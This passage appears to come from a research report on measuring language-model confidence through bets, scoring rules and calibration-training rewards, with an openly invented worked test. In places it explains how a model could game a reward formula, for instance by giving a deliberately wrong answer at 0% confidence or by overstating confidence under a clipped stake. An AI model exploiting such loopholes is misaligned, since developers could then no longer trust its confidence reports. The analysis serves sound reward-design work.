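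Even an experiment that changes only the numbers may be measuring a response to the text rather than to the size of the stake. A researcher could check this by comparing the model's bets when the same stake is written as $10 and as 1,000 cents, and when the stake is $1,000. If the model bet differently on $10 and 1,000 cents, it would be reacting to how the prompt expresses the amount. If it treated those two alike but bet more cautiously on $1,000, that would be better evidence of a human-like effect of stake size.

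## Measuring confidence without the attitude to loss

A bet measures confidence better if the bettor can't lose anything. Psychologists and economists have designed such bets for people. With a language model, a researcher can also ask only for a probability and use a program to check whether that probability is high enough to justify an answer.

### Betting on the answer or on a card

Dienes and Seth tried what they call no-loss gambling on 30 students, alongside their wagering and verbal groups. Each student judged whether a string of letters followed the hidden grammar. The student then shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "sweet" and the other "no sweet", picked one, and chose whether to bet on the judgment or on the card. Students won a sweet if they bet on a correct judgment or on the "sweet" card, and lost nothing if the bet failed. Students who felt that the choice made no difference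 had to bet on the card, so the method doesn't depend on how they break ties.

| | Wagering | Verbal report | No-loss gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence responses | 63% | 46% | 28% |
| Accuracy overall | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| Accuracy gap between high and low confidence | 10.5 points | 15.2 points | 17 points |
| Correlation of that gap with the lottery offers | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

The clearest difference is in the first row. Students bet on the card on only 28% of trials, which suggests that many of the low wagers in the other group were not guesses. The larger accuracy gap is weaker evidence for the method, because its difference from the wagering gap was only marginally significant (p = .089) and the no-loss group was also better at the task, which can widen the gap.

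The last row supports the claim that risk aversion no longer matters, but less firmly than the article suggests. The article reports a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.11 for the correlation of 0.04. The standard formula, which matches the article's other intervals, gives about −0.33 to 0.39 for 30 people, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The method's design is a better reason to trust it.

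When the students bet on the card, 58% of their grammar judgments were still correct. They therefore had some knowledge that they trusted no more than chance, and dislike of losing cannot explain this. Mealor and Dienes used an improved version of the method in *No-loss gambling shows the speed of the unconscious* and also found accuracy above chance when people bet on a random process.

### Why the attitude to risk cancels

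Both bets in no-loss gambling have the same two outcomes, a sweet or no sweet. Call the values of these outcomes to the student v and w. The bet on the judgment is worth pv + (1 − p)w, and the bet on the card is worth 0.5v + 0.5w. The difference is

(p − 0.5)(v − w)

Anyone who would rather have a sweet than no sweet should bet on the judgment when p is above 50%. Loss aversion and the curvature of the utility function can change v and w, but not the sign of the difference. A student who finds it painful to go without a sweet risks the same loss with either bet. Doubling the prize doesn't change which bet is better either. Ordinary wagering has four possible results, such as winning or losing one sweet or two, and their values do not cancel in this way.

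The argument assumes that a bet on an answer held with 70% confidence is as attractive as a bet on a device with a 70% chance of winning. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the card, while someone who enjoys relying on their own judgment may avoid it. Dienes and Seth had students pick a card themselves so that both bets involved an active choice, but this does not remove a dislike of unknown odds. The same problem could affect a model such as Qwen3-4B, which strongly preferred known odds in the experiment by Tak and colleagues.

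Two cards also show only whether p is above 50%. Dienes and Seth suggest other combinations, such as three cards with two winners, which would move the cut-off to 67%.

### Naming the equivalent lottery

Instead of offering many sets of cards, an experimenter can use the method of matching probabilities and ask for the chance at which the player would be indifferent. The player holds a ticket that wins a prize if their answer is right, and names the lowest chance of winning, r, for which they would swap it for a lottery ticket with the same prize. A computer then draws a chance q at random. If q is below r, the player keeps the original ticket. Otherwise, the player receives a lottery ticket that wins with probability q.

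Suppose a player is 70% sure but names 50%. If the computer draws 60%, the player has to give up a 70% chance for a 60% one. If the player names 90% and the computer draws 80%, the player keeps a 70% chance and misses an 80% one. When every q from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the overall chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

The player in the example wins 74.5% of the time by naming 70%, 72.5% by naming 50% and 70% by naming 100%. The last term is the squared error of the quadratic rule, but here the error reduces the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it, so naming their true confidence is best for any value of s.

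In *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (2014), Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud compared this method with two others. They showed 113 students two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and asked which contained more. One group then gave matching probabilities, and another rated their confidence from 0 to 100, with no effect on their pay. A third group chose from a list of payment pairs that followed the quadratic rule but did not mention probabilities. Each student did 100 trials with feedback.

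The researchers used each student's accuracy to calculate how often an ideal observer with the same eyesight would report each level of confidence. The last column of the table shows the average distance from that prediction, measured as the largest gap between the actual and predicted cumulative distributions.

| Method | Reports of 50% | Reports of 100% | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
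| Matching probabilities | 3.8% | 22.6% | 0.33 |
| Plain rating | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.42 |
| Quadratic rule | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.42 |

Under the quadratic rule, almost two thirds of the reports were at 50% or 100%. Risk aversion can explain the cluster at 50%, because that option guaranteed 7.5 cents. It cannot explain the cluster at 100%, a level the ideal observer would have reported only 18% of the time. Massoni and colleagues suggest that students may have had trouble translating confidence into payments. The quadratic group also saw a less familiar scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate risk aversion.

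The plain rating was also at a disadvantage because its slider started at 75% and many students left it there. A better slider might have closed some of the gap with matching probabilities. Measured against what the ideal observer would achieve, the students' reports also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well under all three methods.

None of the methods eliminated overconfidence. Across the three groups, students were right on only 86.9% of the trials on which they reported 100% confidence. Matching probabilities remove the effect of attitudes to risk from a report, but they don't correct mistaken beliefs.

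Researchers could offer a language model the same kind of choice. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) already uses prompts that have a model choose between a stated percentage chance of $100 and a chance of $100 described in words. Replacing the words that describe the chance with "if your answer is correct" would turn this into a matching test of confidence.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

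With a model, the simplest remedy is to ask for its confidence without mentioning payoffs. A program then compares the reported confidence c with k/(1 + k) to decide whether to give the answer. Because the program makes the decision, the model's s cannot affect it. This method usually improved scores in RiskEval and would have reduced the excess abstention that Moon found. The same reported confidence can also be used with any penalty.

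But the program also uses whatever confidence the model reports. If a model reports 95% when it should report 60%, the program will give the answer at a penalty of 10 and lose 3.4 points on average. Researchers therefore have to test the quality of the reports across the range of thresholds that users might choose.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that does this, the Behavioral Alignment Score. For each threshold t, they set the matching error penalty, t/(1 − t), and treat a report of c as a decision to answer at every threshold up to c. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 100% gives a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one:

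| Reported confidence | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

The expected score is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only when c = p, so an honest report has the highest expected score. This remains true if the tester gives more weight to high thresholds, as Wu and colleagues suggest for safety-critical uses.

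The quadratic rule penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally, while BAS penalizes overconfidence more. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, reporting 50% lowers the expected BAS score by 0.05, and reporting 90% lowers it by 0.13. By choosing a scoring rule, the tester in effect chooses how heavily to penalize confident mistakes, and others can see that choice.

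A loss-averse model that knew the payoffs and treated them as gains and losses would understate its confidence under the formula, just as it would under the quadratic rule. Asking for confidence without mentioning the payoffs, and calculating the score afterwards, prevents this.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. All 12 scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all 12 scored below zero, the score they would have got by abstaining every time. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same average gap between confidence and accuracy on SimpleQA (68% and 69%), but Llama scored lower (−2.97 against −1.26) because it was wrong more often at confidence levels near 100%.

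Such scores depend partly on where the researchers cap reported confidence. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so they lower any report above 99.99% to that figure. With a cap of 99.9999%, each wrong answer given at 100% confidence would have scored −12.8 instead of −8.2.

Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then taking the most likely one, raised Llama's score to −0.25 but barely changed accuracy. This prompt probably makes it harder for a model to overlook the alternatives. All five models given it still scored below zero.

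The researchers also recalibrated the reports. They used 1,000 other questions to measure how often the model was right at each level of reported confidence, then replaced its reports with those rates. This raised Llama's score to 0.024, but a program that ignored Llama's reports and always entered the model's average accuracy of 19% would score about 0.020. On these questions, recalibration mostly corrected for the model being usually wrong, and added little information about which answers to trust. That also helps explain why 50 questions were enough to recalibrate another model, GPT-oss-120B.

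### Stakes that act during training

Developers can also use payoffs to train a model to report its confidence honestly. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* states that under a proper scoring rule, a risk-neutral agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true confidence. Few people are risk-neutral, but ordinary reinforcement learning is. It adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward, so any loss aversion would have to come from the reward formula.

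Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one loses c². These are the same payments as in the series of threshold bets behind the quadratic rule. The expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting c = p. That expected reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If a developer doubled only the loss for wrong answers, the trained model would understate its confidence and look loss-averse, even though it had only learned to maximize its reward.

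The reward must include the point for a right answer, because with the squared error alone a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive the best possible score. The logarithmic rule has this problem even with the extra point. An honest report then has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. A model that was 50% sure would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably bounded rules, such as the quadratic one, avoid this problem when the point is included.

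They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63%. On six other sets of questions the gap was 0.21, which is below the 0.46 from ordinary training but too large for a tester to rely on the model's reported confidence.

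*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to a wager. Its models search Wikipedia several times before answering. They state their confidence after the last search and again after the answer, and each statement serves as a stake. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model that states confidence c gets a reward of c if it is right and −c if it is wrong. If its probability of being right is p, the expected reward is (2p − 1)c. Because this is linear in c, a model free to choose its stake does best with the highest one when p is above 50% and the lowest one when p is below 50%. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected reward is 0.12 for reporting 60% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

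Xu and colleagues recognised that such stakes could drive confidence to extremes and disrupt training, so they clipped the reports. Those above 90% count as 90%, and those below 10% count as 10%. Clipping removes the incentive to go beyond those limits but does not make the rule proper. At 60% confidence, any report of 90% or more earns 0.18, which is more than the honest report of 60% earns.

The researchers' evidence for clipping is mixed. In the main setting, the average calibration error falls from 0.518 to 0.178 with clipping. But all four averages listed for training without clipping are identical to those for ordinary training with no stake, so the results of ordinary training may have been entered in that row by mistake. A more believable estimate of clipping's effect comes from rewarding only the confidence stated after the answer. In that setting, clipping lowered the error from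 0.221 to 0.172 and raised accuracy from 33.6% to 36.7%.

Xu and colleagues also trained the same models with the quadratic reward. The table gives averages over eight sets of questions. Separation is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, quadratic | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
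| Qwen2.5-7B, clipped stake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quadratic | 36.8% | 0.134 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, clipped stake | 36.7% | 0.160 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-4B, quadratic | 32.6% | 0.186 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-4B, clipped stake | 35.9% | 0.182 | 0.726 |

The clipped stake did better than its formula would suggest, perhaps partly because training stopped before the models reached the extreme reports that would have earned the most. The stake also rewards a model for telling likely answers from unlikely ones, which is what separation measures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two formulas, because the stake models received rewards for two statements of confidence.

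A model can also easily have a low calibration error without giving useful reports. Rescaling the confidence of the ordinarily trained Qwen2.5-7B gave an error of 0.151, lower than either reward achieved with that model, but a separation of only 0.538. The quadratic rule is safer for a developer who wants a probability to compare with many thresholds, because more training should bring the reports closer to p instead of pushing them towards 10% and 90%.

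### A worked test for a language model

The following test is original to this report, and its results are invented examples. The test first estimates a model's s from bets with known odds, then uses bets to study the model's confidence.

The model first answers 1,200 four-option questions, split equally between easy, medium and hard, with no mention of points. In new conversations, the model sees each question with its earlier answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The researcher asks for each probability five times and averages the results.

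These conversations have to be separate from the bets. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for the probability of events such as a student dropping out, then asked again while also presenting a decision with payoffs. When the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. A model that is 70% sure when asked only for a probability, but 50% sure once it sees the payoffs, will stop accepting even-odds bets, as if its s were 2.3.

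Some of the movement in reports is only noise. If single reports vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula that Yamin and colleagues use gives an average difference of about 9 points between one new report and the mean of five old ones, even when nothing has changed. Researchers should therefore first measure this noise by repeating identical prompts.

Next, the model decides whether to submit or withhold each saved answer. It sees the decision with two penalties, each in a penalty form and an equivalent gain-only form:

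| Points for right, wrong, withholding | Neutral cut-off | Cut-off when s = 2, counting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 20, 0, 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 10, −30, 0 | 75% | 86% |
| 40, 0, 30 | 75% | 75% |

The researcher also multiplies all the points by 10 and by 100, which makes 12 versions. Each decision takes place in a new conversation, and the model isn't shown any results until the end.

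Combining three levels of difficulty with three stake sizes shows whether larger stakes make the model more cautious or worse at judging its answers. Caution should raise the cut-off by a similar amount at every level of difficulty. If bets on hard questions instead stop separating right answers from wrong ones at large stakes, that would resemble Fleming and Dolan's result with their shortest displays. The researcher should also compare easy and hard answers with the same measured confidence. If the model submits a larger share of the easy ones, it may be reacting to how hard a question looks.

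The test needs many questions. If confidence is spread evenly between 25% and 100%, raising the cut-off from 73% to 79% changes only 8% of the decisions, or 96 out of 1,200. Finding that payoff size has no effect would also be hard to interpret. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that larger real payoffs increase people's risk aversion but larger hypothetical ones don't change it, and whether a model treats such a task as real is open to debate.

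### Estimating s before the model bets on itself

To estimate s, the researcher replaces the saved answer with a random draw that has a stated chance of success, keeping the payoffs and the rest of the wording the same. The chances run from 5% to 95%, in steps of one percentage point near the neutral cut-offs. The estimate is the chance at which the model accepts the bet half the time. Smolin and Wilder estimated cut-offs for each wording this way, fitting a curve to the decisions.

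In the penalty form, s is the odds at the cut-off divided by k. With equal gains and losses (k = 1), a cut-off of 52% gives s = 0.52/0.48, or about 1.1, and a cut-off of 67% gives about 2. If the cut-off is also 67% in the gain-only version, the model may be measuring gains and losses relative to the points it would get for withholding, or it may be reluctant to take any gamble. A cut-off that is high only in the penalty form is better evidence of loss aversion relative to zero.

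The model then makes the same decisions about its own answers, and the researcher finds the cut-off again, this time on the scale of measured confidence. The odds that the researcher measures may differ from the odds the model uses when it bets. If the measured odds are m times as high, then

apparent s = m × true s

Overconfidence can therefore make s look too low or too high, depending on where it enters. In the table, "overconfident" means the odds are twice what they should be, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right counts as 67%. All the bets have equal gains and losses.

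| Researcher's measure of p | Estimate behind the bets | True s | Measured cut-off | Apparent s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Overconfident | 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Overconfident | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Overconfident report | Accurate | 1 | 67% | 2 |
| Overconfident report | Same as report | 1 | 50% | 1 |

In the first row, a model that weighs losses and gains equally appears risk-seeking because it bets on answers that are right only a third of the time. In the second, overconfidence completely hides strong loss aversion. In the third, the model overstates its confidence but bets sensibly, so a researcher who relied on its stated confidence would conclude that it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

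The bets with known odds help distinguish these cases. Suppose they give s = 1.1, but the bets on the model's own answers give an apparent s of 2.2 when the researcher calculates it from stated confidence. Then m is 2, and the model bets as if its odds of being right were half those implied by its stated confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right only 67% of the time, the bets are better calibrated than the reports. If those answers are right 80% of the time, the model bets too cautiously on its own answers.

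One possible reason for such caution is a dislike of unknown odds. To test for it, the researcher offers the model a choice between 100 points if its answer is right and a stated chance of 100 points, and finds the chance at which the model is indifferent. The researcher then repeats the test with 100 points if the answer is wrong. If only belief matters, the two chances should add up to 100%, as 67% and 33% do. If they are 67% and 20%, the missing 13 percentage points suggest that the model avoids unknown odds whichever way it bets.

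### Checking that the model uses the payoffs

All of these estimates assume that the points affect the model's decisions. Suppose a model ignores them and submits every answer it thinks is more than 75% likely to be right. With a 10-point gain, the formula gives s = 3 if the loss is 10 points and s = 1 if it is 30. A real attitude to loss should give roughly the same s at both penalties, so the difference would reveal the fixed cut-off.

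Some versions of the decision should have only one sensible choice. If withholding earns 20 points and a right answer only 10, the model should withhold every time. If withholding loses 20 points and a wrong answer only 10, it should submit every time. A model that behaves the same way in both versions is not using the points, and any value of s fitted to its bets is meaningless.

The researcher should also look for questions on which the model withholds its answer when a mistake loses 10 points but submits it when a mistake loses 30. A few such reversals could be noise, so the researcher should compare them with how often the model changes its decision when the same prompt is repeated. Swapping the order of the two choices and renaming them shows whether the model tends to choose the first option or the one labelled "submit". If these changes move the cut-off as much as tripling the penalty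 does, the bets depend more on how the prompt is written than on the model's confidence or its attitude to loss.
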